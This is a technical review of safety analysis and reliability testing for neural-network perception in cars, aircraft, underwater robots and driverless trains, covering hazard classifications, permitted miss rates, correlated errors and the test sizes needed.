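An analysis that starts from wrong outputs can miss harm caused by correct ones. In *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, Smith, Denney and Pai (2020) propose a second classification for use alongside FMEA, based on whether an output is accurate and, separately, whether it puts the whole system into a dangerous state. Suppose a lane-keeping network must report the distance to the edge of the lane to within 20 centimetres, but the car leaves its lane whenever the error exceeds 15. An error of 17 centimetres is dangerous but meets the requirement, because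 the requirement is wrong. An FMEA would not list this error, since it defines a failure mode as a departure from what was required.

Smith and colleagues give the example of a road where removed lane markings are still faintly visible. If the developers left such roads out of the training data, the network may find the old markings, locate them correctly and report an accurate distance to a lane that no longer exists. The car then steers into the neighbouring lane. This output is accurate if the specification requires the network to report lane markings, but it is a false detection if the network has to report the lanes currently in force. A more careful specification would therefore allow an ordinary FMEA to cover some of these cases.

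Their other example is harder to deal with in this way. A drone's collision-avoidance software has learned by trial and error to avoid other aircraft by banking left, which works in most situations. But when two aircraft meet head-on, the rules of the air require both to bank right. If the other pilot follows the rules and the drone banks left, they turn towards the same side and may collide. This software chooses manoeuvres and is not a perception network, but a perception network can also do well on the measure it was trained on and still be unsafe among other people's aircraft.

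Smith and colleagues also distinguish between behaviour that developers could have expected based on validation and behaviour that emerges only in service, because the remedies differ. Developers can largely prevent the expected hazards, for example by adding roads with removed markings to the training data. For the unexpected ones, they have to rely more on detecting trouble while the system runs and recovering from it. This distinction improves on an output-only table, but Smith and colleagues support it with short hypothetical cases and do not test it on a working system.

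### Tracing errors back to data and training

Two methods from the University of Liverpool examine more of the network's internals. The first, HILLS, extends HAZOP, the guideword method from the chemical industry. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) applies HILLS to an underwater robot that has to find a dock with its camera and steer into it. The YOLO network detects and locates objects in the images. The analysts go through the guidewords once each for the whole robot, the development of the network, and the network's layers.

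The analysis of the whole robot resembles an ordinary HAZOP. In one entry, the network stops receiving camera data, the robot takes no action, and the current pushes it off course. The remedies include acoustic guidance as a second sensing method, a check for blank camera images, and a rule that the robot keeps its distance when it is uncertain. The analysis at this level also includes misclassification as a possible cause of a crash, but no causes of the misclassification itself.

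The analysis of development identifies some possible causes of the network's errors. People may have labelled the training images wrongly, the data may be incomplete, or an attacker may have added harmful images to the training set. Each problem has its own remedy, such as checking the labels or recording where the data came from. Qi and colleagues call these problems "latent hazards" because a wrong label, for example, causes no harm until the network makes an error and the robot acts on it.

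The entries for the network's layers are less convincing. They include a layer that discards too much of the image, a badly chosen filter size and too few layers, with remedies such as choosing a better size or adding layers. This is sound general advice, but Qi and colleagues do not show that any of these problems caused an error in the robot's detector. They also suggest that analysts can skip this level if they have found and mitigated every hazard at the two higher levels, assuming that remedies there are easier.

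The second method, DeepSTPA, extends systems theoretic process analysis (STPA), which treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts draw the loop that connects sensors, controllers and machinery. For each command, they ask whether harm could follow if the controller fails to give it, gives it when it should not, gives it too early or too late, or applies it for too long or too short a time. In a car, failing to command braking is an unsafe control action, and one possible cause is failure to detect a pedestrian.

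Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with machine learning in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*. They list only two that cover development as well as operation, and none that covers the internal structure of a component. Their own method, DeepSTPA, covers both. It treats the developer as a controller whose "commands" include the choice of training settings, and it includes each layer of the network in the control loop.

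The test case is an emergency braking system whose network learns by trial and error in simulation. Ordinary STPA finds that the network may fail to give the correct braking signal. DeepSTPA also finds that a developer may have chosen the wrong training settings or designed an incomplete reward, the score that measures the network's performance during training. Inside the network, a layer may pass on too little information, or the network may misestimate the value of an action. The suggested remedies are changes to training, such as more varied data and extra reward signals.

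DeepSTPA adds more explanations for a failure that STPA had already found, a wrong braking signal. The new entries all lead through that signal to the same short list of possible harms (damage to the car, damage to its surroundings, injury to people). Qi and colleagues therefore overstate the difference when they conclude that DeepSTPA identifies hazards and causes "comprehensively" and STPA only "partially". They also designed DeepSTPA themselves, and they compare the two methods with verbal ratings instead of counts. By their own ratings, the extra detail raises time, cost and difficulty from low to high.

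Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, start instead with general weaknesses of neural networks. They take five from Sämann and colleagues: networks may perform poorly in unfamiliar scenes, compute too slowly, be hard to explain, produce implausible outputs and be sensitive to tiny disturbances. For a car's camera system, they analyse how each weakness could cause an accident (safety analysis) and how an attacker could exploit it (security analysis).

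The safety and security analyses rank the weaknesses differently. Pavlitska and colleagues consider implausible outputs, such as a pedestrian floating in mid-air, a fairly small safety problem but a larger security problem, because an attacker could provoke them deliberately. Slow computation is a clear safety hazard, since the car may brake too late for a driver to step in, but the security analysis rates it as medium or low risk. Unfamiliar scenes and sensitivity to disturbances matter in both analyses. The rankings are the authors' judgement, as they acknowledge, and do not come from incident data.

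In one of their attacks, an attacker puts a sticker on a vehicle and the network outputs an empty road. An FMEA based only on outputs would record a missed vehicle, just as it would for a vehicle missed in fog, which can hide the difference in how often the two occur. Pai's formula weights each image by how often it occurs in service, but an attacker can make a very rare image occur at will. A miss rate measured in normal traffic therefore gives no assurance against this attack.

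Their safety analysis also lists opacity as a separate entry, because developers who cannot debug a network may not discover how it fails. A table based only on the network's outputs could not include this entry, because opacity is not a wrong output.

### Three cameras on a runway

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, July 2026) connects causes inside a network to hazards of the whole aircraft. The report analyses a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centre line after touchdown. Its authors work for GE Aerospace and GE Vernova. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored the work, but the report is not FAA policy.

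The aircraft has three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing, and each camera has its own network. Each network estimates from every image how far the aircraft is from the centre line and at what angle it is pointing. A flight computer combines the three results and steers through the autopilot. Misestimation is the main failure mode because these networks do not detect or classify objects. A network can also give no output when a filter in front of it blocks an image that differs too much from the training data.

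Paul and colleagues work down from the aircraft in three steps. At the top, the aircraft may lose its steering or steer wrongly, and both hazards are catastrophic. One level down, all three camera units may fail to deliver data, or their combined data may be dangerously misleading. At the level of the network, the report gives two examples of causes:

- An ordinary disturbance that the training data did not cover, such as noise or a tilted image, makes the network return wrong values.
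- The inputs change over time, for instance after a sensor update, so the filter blocks them and the network returns nothing.

The first cause leads to misleading data and the second to missing data. Paul and colleagues consider a failure potentially catastrophic whether or not a human can override the system, whereas in the traffic detector's table a human override lowers the grade. They chose the strictest assurance level, A, partly to test their method on a demanding case, so the grade is less of a finding than those for the traffic detector.

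The first cause led directly to a requirement that the training data include "all known non-adversarial input parameter variations" that can affect the output. An output-only table could not have produced this requirement. Its weak point is the word "known", which excludes variations that nobody has thought of.

The network's test results also show a weakness that neither cause describes. Paul and colleagues use a network that other researchers had trained on about 179,000 simulated images, about 45,000 of them night scenes. On test images, its mean squared error was four to six times as high at night as in the three daytime conditions. Because the network had trained on night images, night was neither a disturbance missing from the training data nor a change in the inputs. The two causes are only examples, but a list of causes can look sensible and still leave out the largest measured error.

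Paul and colleagues recognise that a network can always return a wrong value for an ordinary image it has not seen before, and that nothing inside the camera unit can detect this. They therefore count any behaviour of the network that can contribute to a higher-level hazard as a failure, whatever its cause. This black-box definition led to a black-box safeguard, which requires the flight computer to announce a failure if the three networks disagree for ten cycles in a row. The safeguard works equally well for noise, darkness or an unidentified cause, as long as the three networks do not make the same mistake at the same time.

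### Whether effects are enough

The main objection to output-only analysis is that it names an effect without suggesting a repair. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, illustrates the problem with a network that detects pedestrians. Each type of wrong output has at least two possible explanations:

| Wrong output | Weakness behind it | Repair during development | Safeguard in operation |
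|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassification | copes badly with new scenes | balanced training data | none |
| Misclassification | unreliable confidence | rescaled confidence scores | none |
| Missed detection | sensitive to small changes in the image | training on deliberately disturbed images | calculated limits on the disturbance the network can tolerate |
| Missed detection | copes badly with new scenes | balanced training data | comparison with another sensor |
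| False detection | relies on misleading patterns in the training data | better training data | plausibility checks |
| False detection | conditions have changed since training | none | detection of unfamiliar inputs |

The objection is right that a developer cannot tell from the wrong output alone which repair to try, as with the missed stop sign that Abrecht and colleagues describe.

The engineers who design the rest of the vehicle can argue that they do not need to know why the network failed. To decide whether a missed aircraft is hazardous or catastrophic, Cima and colleagues had to know who was flying, whether anything announced the failure and whether another aircraft was close, but they did not need to know about the training data. Many safeguards also work regardless of the cause. The underwater robot can keep its distance from obstacles, and a car can slow down in bad weather. A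 separate part of Cima and colleagues' report covers how to find out why the network missed an object.

The reply is convincing for ranking hazards and for deciding how rare an error has to be. It is less convincing when the safeguard is a second sensor or network, because the cause of an error then determines whether both fail at once. An output-only table would contain the same entry for a large error caused by darkness as for one caused by dirt on a camera lens. The flight computer will detect the error from a dirty lens because the other two runway networks will disagree with the affected one, but darkness may make all three wrong in the same direction, leaving no disagreement to detect.

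Burton also argues that measured failure rates alone are typically not enough to show that a network is safe. Errors cluster in particular conditions, so even a large test set will make the network look better than it is if too few of its images come from those conditions. Engineers who know something about the causes of the errors can choose test images more sensibly and judge whether errors will come singly or in long runs.

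Burton still keeps the output-level requirement. In his pedestrian detector example, the network must correctly detect every pedestrian within a critical range in any sequence of N images, often and accurately enough to avoid a collision. He leaves engineers to set N, the range and the detection rate for each vehicle. Paul and colleagues face the same gap in aviation. They list as an open question how to give a network a failure probability comparable to a traditional sensor's.

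## From a safety target to a permitted miss rate per image

The airport sign-warning system is one example of how to give a network such a probability. Pai starts from the safety target for the hazard, works down the fault tree to the network and its confirmation rule, and then calculates how often the network may miss a No Entry sign in a single image. The result, about one image in eight, is surprisingly lenient and depends on an assumption about how misses cluster.

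### From flight hours to signs

Both hazards of the warning system are minor, so each may occur at most 10⁻³ times per flight hour. Pai reports taking the numbers further down the tree from the 2024 assessment by Dmitriev and colleagues so that readers can compare the two analyses. Any one branch of the tree is enough to make the warning malfunction, so the branch probabilities add up and sign detection can have only part of the total. With an average flight of four hours, the target at the top of the tree is 4×10⁻³ per flight. Missed signs are allotted a tenth of that, or 4×10⁻⁴ per flight.

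The aircraft meets two No Entry signs on an average flight, so Pai halves the 4×10⁻⁴ per flight to 2×10⁻⁴. Pai calls this a probability per taxi operation, but because of the halving it makes more sense as the probability of failing to confirm one sign. A cockpit display can fail in any hour of the flight, whereas the detector can miss a sign only when there is one. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025) makes the same distinction between a failure rate per unit of time, for systems that run continuously, and a probability of failure per demand, for systems that act when needed. Each sign is a demand in this sense, so on a route with ten No Entry signs, the same 4×10⁻⁴ per flight would allow 4×10⁻⁵ per sign.

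Pai changes the earlier fault tree in two places. One change is the correction mentioned earlier, which moves a missing warning from loss of the function to malfunction. It doesn't change any numbers because the two hazards have the same grade and target. If their grades had differed, the network would have inherited the wrong target from the earlier tree.

Pai also moves the confirmation rule into the same component as the network. The earlier assessment assigned the rule to the braking controller and called it tracking. The 2×10⁻⁴ limit now applies to the network and the rule together, so they can meet it even if the network errs often, as long as the rule compensates for enough of the errors.

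### Twelve images and six hits

The system has about 1.2 seconds to confirm a sign. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots, or 15.4 metres per second, and the network has to detect the sign from at most 85 metres away. The pilot needs three seconds to react, during which the aircraft covers 46 metres, and braking at 6 metres per second squared takes another 20. That leaves about 19 metres for detection. The rule uses 12 images, so the network has to process about ten a second.

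A hit is an image in which the network returns a correct box with the correct label, and every other output is a miss. The rule confirms the sign if at least 6 of the 12 images are hits, in any order, so seven misses are enough to suppress the warning. Let p be the probability of a miss in one image. If the images are independent of each other, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution:

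P(sign not confirmed) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 7 to 12

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 12 images are misses, and the rest of each term is the probability that exactly those images are misses. For p = 0.1, the first term is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or 4.7×10⁻⁵, and the other five raise the total only to 5×10⁻⁵, a quarter of the target. The total reaches the target of 2×10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124.

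Pai uses both values of p, setting a limit of 0.124 on the true miss rate over all the images the camera could deliver in service and a limit of 0.1 on the miss rate in testing. Nobody can measure the true rate exactly, and the gap between the limits allows for a test set that makes the network look better than it is. Pai calculates that keeping the measurement error within half of that gap takes about 26,000 independent images.

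The permitted miss rate depends strongly on how many hits the rule requires. The same formula would permit a miss rate of only about 0.08 if the rule required seven hits, and about 0.17 if it required five. Requiring fewer hits allows the network to miss more often, but also makes it easier for false detections to trigger a warning.

The earlier assessment combined a rule of five hits with a permitted miss rate of 0.19. Pai reports that the assessment used a Poisson distribution with little justification, although it acknowledged that the binomial would be more precise. The Poisson distribution is a good approximation when an event is rare and has many opportunities to occur, but misses in about one image in five are not rare, and there are only 12 images. With a rule of five hits and a miss rate of 0.19, the binomial formula gives about 4×10⁻⁴, twice the target. The choice of distribution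 explains part of the difference between 0.19 and 0.124, but most of it comes from Pai's stricter rule.

One of Pai's other requirements is harder to defend. It caps the proportion of misses among the 12 images at 0.187, the expected proportion plus one standard deviation, so three misses exceed it. A network that misses each image independently with a probability of exactly 0.1 would exceed the cap in 11 per cent of encounters, and in nearly all of these the rule would still confirm the sign.

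### When misses come together

The binomial formula is valid only if misses are independent from one image to the next. All 12 images are taken within little more than a second, during which the sun, the rain and the dirt on the sign hardly change. A deterministic network that has just missed the sign will probably miss it again in an almost identical image. In the extreme case, the network either detects the sign in all 12 images of an encounter or misses it in all 12. The confirmation rule then has no effect, and the system fails to confirm one sign in ten.

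Most networks will lie between these extremes. The table compares five invented networks, all with an average miss rate of 0.1 per image.

| How the misses fall | Signs not confirmed | Compared with the target |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, at the same rate everywhere | 5×10⁻⁵ | a quarter |
| Independently, except that the network misses one sign in 1,000 in all 12 images | 1×10⁻³ | 5 times |
| Independently, but at 0.01 in half of the encounters and 0.19 in the other half | 1.4×10⁻³ | 7 times |
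| In runs, where half of all misses lead to another miss in the next image | 1.1×10⁻² | 54 times |
| All 12 images alike | 0.1 | 500 times |

In the second row, signs that the network misses in every image account for only about 1 per cent of all misses, so a tester who looked at the average rate would not notice them. They still make the target unattainable, because 2×10⁻⁴ allows at most one such sign in 5,000, even if the network is otherwise perfect. The runs in the fourth row are also short, lasting two images on average, or a fifth of a second.

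Pai concedes that successive images are not independent, but replies that the formula only sets requirements, which testers have to verify with realistic, correlated image sequences. Pai adds that random misses lie between the best case, where the network always detects the sign, and the worst case, where it never does.

This reply works for the requirement on the whole component but not for the limit per image. If testers run the network and the rule together on real encounters and show that fewer than 2 signs in 10,000 go unconfirmed, it no longer matters how the misses cluster, though the test takes thousands of encounters. Pai writes that the requirements meet the target "by construction", but for the per-image limit of 0.1 this is true only if misses are independent. Every network in the table meets that limit, but only the first meets the target.

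A network can also be safe without meeting the limit. Suppose it always misses the sign in the first four images, when the sign is farthest away, and always detects it in the other eight. Its miss rate is 0.33, yet the rule confirms every sign. Random misses lie between the best and worst cases for any network that is neither perfect nor useless, but that doesn't show whether a particular network does better or worse than random. The 0.1 limit is a reasonable goal for developers at the start of a project, but it can't replace a test on whole encounters.

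### When to expect correlated errors

Daedalean's traffic detector also relies on conventional software to combine single-image results. Cima and colleagues explain that standard filtering methods, such as the Kalman filter used in tracking, assume that the network's errors average zero, that engineers know how widely the errors scatter, and that the error at one moment is uncorrelated with the error at the next.

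Isolated errors fit these assumptions. *Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors* (2019) deals with such misses, which it defines as frames where the network's score for an object drops by at least a tenth, to below 0.6, but is at least 0.5 in the frames immediately before and after.

Persistent errors violate the assumptions. Cima and colleagues attribute them to gaps in what the network has learned and warn that they produce "sequences of heightened errors". They suggest that developers first improve the training data and, if that fails, find the conditions in which the errors occur and deal with them separately. They also point out that a guarantee on the average error over the whole operating domain can hide weak regions, as in the third row of the table, so testers should also calculate averages for parts of the domain. Cima and colleagues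 give no figures for how strongly the traffic detector's errors correlate, and the analysis of its tracking software is not public.

For cars, *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) shows that wrongly assuming independent misses can make a tracker underestimate the probability that a car exists. In one recording, a lidar-based detector follows a distant car for some time, loses it for three time steps and then finds it again. The misses are probably due to the distance and the car's black surfaces, which absorb laser light. Suppose the tracker's estimated probability that the car exists was 99.9 per cent before the misses. If the tracker treats misses as independent events with a probability of 5 per cent each, three misses in a row reduce its estimate to 11 per cent. If it instead allows for objects becoming temporarily undetectable, the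 estimate falls only to 87.5 per cent. In this second case, slightly more than half of all misses are followed by another miss, much as in the fourth row of the table.

Motro and Ghosh then used ten recorded scenes with 281 vehicles to test a tracker that allows for persistent errors. Allowing for persistent misses hardly improved the results. A standard accuracy score rose from 86.4 to 86.6 with the stronger of two lidar detectors, and from 73.4 to 74.7 with the weaker one. Allowing for persistent false detections had a much larger effect, raising the scores from 81.4 to 86.6 and from 60.6 to 74.7. The effect for misses may be small because the tracker separately handles objects hidden behind others, which removes one of the main causes of long runs of misses. An average tracking score is also a poor measure of rare, long misses, which matter most for safety.

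### Independence between channels

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) starts from a target that is numerically 10,000 times stricter. The system looks for obstacles in front of driverless freight trains. The hazard is that it reports a clear track when there is an obstacle, which may happen at most 10⁻⁷ times per hour. The paper concludes from published performance data that a single channel, consisting of a sensor and a network, cannot achieve this rate.

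Gleirscher and colleagues therefore look for independence between channels. One channel uses a network and the other conventional image processing, and a voter reports an obstacle as soon as either channel does. If each channel missed one obstacle in 1,000 and the misses were independent, both would miss only one in a million. They require a statistical test of this independence. With three such pairs and another voter, the calculated hazard rate falls below the target for trains travelling at up to 120 km/h.

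A second channel can help with the persistent misses that Pai's rule cannot handle, provided that their cause does not also affect that channel. However, the voter reports an obstacle if either channel detects one, so a false detection in either channel causes a false alarm. The calculation covers only missed obstacles and sets no limit on how often the train may brake unnecessarily.

### What the limit on misses leaves out

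Pai's limit has the same gap. A network that reported a No Entry sign in every image would meet the limit with a miss rate of zero. Pai analyses only encounters with a real sign and assumes that nothing else in view resembles one. The fault tree includes false confirmations, but the derivation sets no limit for them, and Pai acknowledges that this makes the requirements too optimistic.

A rough calculation suggests that such a limit might be much stricter than the limit on misses, because the aircraft spends most of its time with no sign in view. If the aircraft taxis for ten minutes without passing a sign, the network processes 6,000 images at ten images a second. These form 500 separate groups of 12, and each group could confirm a sign that does not exist. If false detections were independent and could use up the whole 2×10⁻⁴, the network could return a false detection in slightly less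 than 3 per cent of images.

False detections can also persist. In another recording, Motro and Ghosh's weaker lidar detector repeatedly reported a vehicle beside the road where there was probably only a bicycle, a signpost and some barrier poles. It gave each detection a confidence of only about 0.15. A simplified calculation that treats four such detections as independent evidence gives a 99.8 per cent probability that the vehicle exists. A confirmation rule will also confirm a false sign if the network keeps reporting it.

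Pai's method covers misclassification in only one direction. It counts an image as a miss if the network labels a No Entry sign as something else, but the derivation excludes false detections, where the network labels another sign as No Entry. Pai suggests replacing the binomial distribution with a multinomial one, which allows more than two outcomes per image.

The method does not treat misestimation separately either, because a badly placed box counts as a miss. For a network that reports a distance or an angle, it would first need a rule for how large an error must be to count. Pai leaves such tasks to future work.

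### Distance and speed errors in a model for cars

Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, provide such a rule for cars that follow other vehicles. MTBF stands for mean time between failures, and a failure here is a collision. Errors of Type II make a situation appear safer than it is. The system may miss the car ahead, report it as farther away than it is, or report it as faster. Errors of Type I, such as a false detection or a distance that is too short, make the situation appear more dangerous. The collision rate is then:

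λ = λ₁ · S₁ + λ₂ · S₂

λ₁ and λ₂ are the rates at which the two types of error occur, and S₁ and S₂ are the probabilities of being in a traffic situation where such an error causes a collision. The mean time between failures is 1/λ.

To decide whether a distance error counts, Oboril and colleagues compare it with the safe following distance from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a formal model of safe driving. A Type II error counts if

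reported distance > safe distance > real distance

The car then calculates that it has enough room when it does not. The same test counts a missed car as having an infinite reported distance, so a missed detection is the extreme case of a misestimation.

Suppose an automated car travels at 130 km/h behind another at 90 km/h. Both can brake at 8 metres per second squared, and the automated car reacts after half a second. By simple braking physics, it needs a gap of about 60 metres, but the real gap is 55. If the system reports 58 metres, the error does not count, because the reported gap is still too short and the car brakes. If it reports 65 metres, the car does not brake and the error counts.

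A speed error can have the same effect even if the distance is right. If the system reports that the car ahead is travelling at 100 km/h, the calculated safe gap shrinks to 51 metres and the real gap of 55 metres appears sufficient. The formula from Oboril and colleagues compares only distances, so a tester would have to calculate the safe distance from both the reported speeds and the true ones to catch this error.

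This test is better than a fixed tolerance of, say, 10 per cent, because it accounts for the direction of the error and how much room the car has. It is also crude, because it checks only whether the car recognises the danger. A car that is 30 metres too close but estimates that it is 5 metres too close passes, although it may brake too gently.

Oboril and colleagues apply the model to German motorways, using drone footage of traffic. They find that a car spends about 20 per cent of its time in situations where a Type II error could cause a collision, for example behind a braking vehicle. A target mean time of 10⁶ hours between severe collisions, about eight times the human figure, therefore allows only one dangerous miss per 200,000 hours.

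They then measured the miss rate of a lidar-based network on 1.4 hours of recordings from a public dataset. The network had three dangerous misses totaling 17 frames, which corresponds to about 12 missed frames per hour and a severe collision every 0.4 hours. The result is only an illustration, because the network was a research model with a single sensor and the calculation assumed that every missed vehicle was standing still.

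The calculation also counts every frame as a new situation. Counting the three misses instead of the 17 frames would make the calculated time between collisions almost six times as long. Ignoring correlation therefore makes this network look worse, although it makes the sign detector look better. The error rate per frame is the wrong quantity in both cases because it does not distinguish one long miss from many short ones. Oboril and colleagues acknowledge the problem and plan to include the duration of errors.

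Their worked example leaves out distance and speed errors, which they consider negligible compared with misses on a motorway, but they give no measurements to support this. The model shows where misestimation belongs in the calculation, but someone still has to supply the numbers for it.

Multiplying λ by S also assumes that perception errors are no more common in dangerous situations than elsewhere. Popov, Buerkle and colleagues point out in *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures* (2022) that a dangerous environment may be especially hard to perceive. Heavy spray, for example, could both hide the car ahead and lengthen the braking distance. The product would then underestimate the collision rate.

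Popov and colleagues model the car as moving between several states. It may be in normal traffic, or in a dangerous situation that it has recognised, overlooked or recognised late, or it may be reacting to a danger that does not exist. From the motorway data they estimate that a dangerous situation arises about every 18 seconds. The probability of an accident within 9,100 hours is almost 2 per cent if the car overlooks one in 10,000 of these situations, and about 8 per cent if it overlooks five in 10,000. Both probabilities assume that about one in 10,000 overlooked dangers ends in an accident.

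Dangers that the car recognises can matter more than those it misses. If one in a million recognised dangers led to an accident, the probability of an accident over the same period would exceed 80 per cent, because there are so many of them. A strict limit on missed detections is of little use if the rest of the car responds badly to what it has detected. False alarms had almost no effect, but Popov and colleagues had assumed they very rarely cause accidents.

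Popov and colleagues' model also predicts the same risk whether the car overlooks a danger for 0.8 seconds or 3.2 seconds on average, because the assumed probability of an accident is the same however long the danger is overlooked. In the stopped-car example, which Salvi and colleagues also use, the tracker bridges eight missed frames without harm, but 14 in a row lead to a crash. At ten frames a second, these runs would last 0.8 and 1.4 seconds, both within the range for which the model predicts the same risk.

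## What testing from the outside can show

A permitted miss rate is only useful if testers can check whether a network stays within it. To check this from the outside, testers run the network on images in which people have marked the true objects, and count the errors. If the network misses the No Entry sign in 900 of 10,000 images, its measured miss rate is 0.09. Its true rate, over all the images the camera could deliver in service, may be higher or lower. The likely gap between the two rates depends on how many images the testers used and how they chose them.

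### How many images a measured rate needs

Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent measurements is likely to stray from its true value:

P(|true rate − measured rate| > ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2nε²)

Here n is the number of test images and ε is the tolerance. If δ is the highest acceptable probability of an error larger than ε, the required number of images is:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

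Pai sets δ to 0.001 and ε to 0.012, which is half the gap between the limit on the true miss rate (0.124) and the limit on the measured miss rate (0.1). The natural logarithm of 2,000 is about 7.6, and dividing it by 0.000288 gives about 26,400 images. Halving ε would quadruple this number, whereas making δ ten times smaller would add only 30 per cent.

Pai points out that the inequality is pessimistic because it holds for any distribution of errors. For a miss rate near 0.1, the usual normal approximation requires only about 6,800 images for the same ε and δ.

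Both calculations apply to a network that the developers finished before the test. If they try 100 networks on the same images and keep the best one, its score will be partly luck. Hoeffding's inequality can cover all 100 networks at once, but the number of images needed rises to about 42,400. If the developers retrain the network on the images it got wrong, the testers need new images.

The images also have to be independent, and the 12 images from one approach to a sign are not. In one of the invented networks above, half of all misses are followed by another miss in the next image. Under a standard correction for correlated data, 12 such images give about as much information on the miss rate as five independent ones, so the test would take roughly 5,200 encounters. If all 12 images succeed or fail together, they count as one image, and the test takes 26,400 encounters.

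Finally, testing requires a correct label for every image, and annotators make mistakes too. The most dangerous mistakes are the ones the test can't detect. If a sign is so faint that both the annotator and the network overlook it, the test counts the image as correct.

### Counting encounters without a miss

Because misses cluster, testers also have to run the network and the confirmation rule together and count the signs that go unconfirmed. Pai's limit for these is 2×10⁻⁴ per sign.

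Suppose that the system fails to confirm a sign with probability p. The probability that it gets through n independent encounters without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence, a system exactly at the limit should pass the test at most one time in 20:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

For p = 2×10⁻⁴, this requires about 15,000 encounters without a failure. If the plan allows one failure, the number rises to about 23,700. Testers have to choose the plan in advance, because a team that keeps extending the test until the results look good will eventually pass a bad system.

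Hoeffding's inequality is poorly suited to such low rates. It would require about 46 million failure-free encounters to support the same conclusion, because it does not account for how little the results vary when failures are rare.

The encounter test does not need much more data than the image test. At the 99.9 per cent confidence that Pai chose for images, the zero-failure rule requires about 34,500 encounters. The image test requires 26,400 encounters if the images within each one are nearly identical. Even then, it does not show whether the confirmation rule can cope with the misses.

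At two signs per flight, 15,000 encounters require 7,500 flights, which is a lot for a research project but little for an airline. Testers could also film signs from a car. But 15,000 passes by the same 20 signs are far from independent, since a network that recognises a sign on one clear morning will probably recognise it on the next.

### Rates too low to test

For a failure rate per hour, the same reasoning gives a failure-free running time of about three divided by the rate.

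| Highest acceptable rate | Failure-free time for 95 per cent confidence | One vehicle running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ per hour | 3,000 hours | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁵ per hour | 300,000 hours | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁷ per hour | 30 million hours | 3,400 years |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion hours | 340,000 years |

The last row is the usual target for a catastrophic failure of a large airliner. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles would still need more than three years to demonstrate 10⁻⁷ and more than three centuries to demonstrate 10⁻⁹, and testing would have to start again after every change to the software.

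This problem is much older than perception networks. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center concluded that classical statistical methods require an impractical amount of testing when lives depend on the software. One of the two alternatives they examined was reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the times between successive failures and assume that the software improves as programmers fix its faults. They found that these models still require too much testing. The models look even less promising for neural networks, because retraining can change all the weights and may introduce errors on images the network previously got right.

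The other approach is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and combine the versions' outputs by voting. This works only if the versions fail independently, and Butler and Finelli object that experiments cannot justify that assumption at very low failure rates. Showing that two versions almost never fail together would take as long as testing a single program to the same target failure rate.

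Littlewood and Strigini (1993) observe in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that the requirements for the most critical software are often near or beyond the limits of the state of the art, and that it is more often difficult to prove that a system meets them than to build one that does.

A clean record proves little on its own. If every failure rate seems equally plausible at the start, a system that has run for t hours without failure has a probability of t/(t + s) of running for another s hours without failure. After 1,000 failure-free hours, that probability is 99 per cent for the next ten hours but only 50 per cent for the next 1,000. Any stronger claim needs evidence besides the record.

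*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating software at SIL 4, the strictest of its four safety integrity levels. The standard also acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Measurement may still be possible for more modest targets. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require it, and a team that only follows a standard may miss an opportunity to reduce risk. The airport warning is a good candidate for measurement because its target is modest, while a driverless train is a harder case.

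### Six channels on a driverless freight train

Gleirscher and colleagues consider freight trains that run without staff on board on ordinary, unfenced European track. They try to reach a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour by combining three pairs of channels. The target corresponds to SIL 3, the second-strictest level, which they justify on the grounds that a freight train hitting an obstacle endangers fewer people than a passenger train would.

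Each channel only has to decide whether there is an obstacle on the track. Peleska, Brüning and colleagues at the University of Bremen (2023) develop the analysis further in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*. They count a wrong obstacle type as harmless, because the train stops for a pedestrian and a car alike. When both channels of a pair report a distance, the voter takes the shorter one, which protects against an overestimate in one channel but not in both. Missed detection is therefore the main hazard, while false detection causes needless stops.

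The hazard rate follows from a few multiplications. Gleirscher and colleagues assume that each channel misses an obstacle with a probability of 0.04, since published results suggest that neither networks nor conventional image processing get below 0.02. They also assume that the train meets an obstacle, or receives badly degraded images, twice in 24 hours. If all misses are independent, the probabilities multiply:

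| Design | Probability of missing an obstacle | Hazard rate per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.04 | 3×10⁻³ |
| One pair | 0.0016 | 1.3×10⁻⁴ |
| Two pairs | 2.6×10⁻⁶ | 2.1×10⁻⁷ |
| Three pairs | 4.1×10⁻⁹ | 3.4×10⁻¹⁰ |

For one pair, Gleirscher and colleagues give 6×10⁻⁵, apparently because of an arithmetic slip, and Peleska and colleagues give the figure in the table. A more detailed model also includes failures of the sensors, the voter and the wiring, but these contribute very little compared with the perception errors.

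With three pairs, the calculated rate is almost 300 times lower than the target. Even if each channel missed one obstacle in ten, the calculated rate would be 8×10⁻⁸, which still meets the target. Whether three pairs are enough therefore depends very little on how accurately anyone measures the 0.04.

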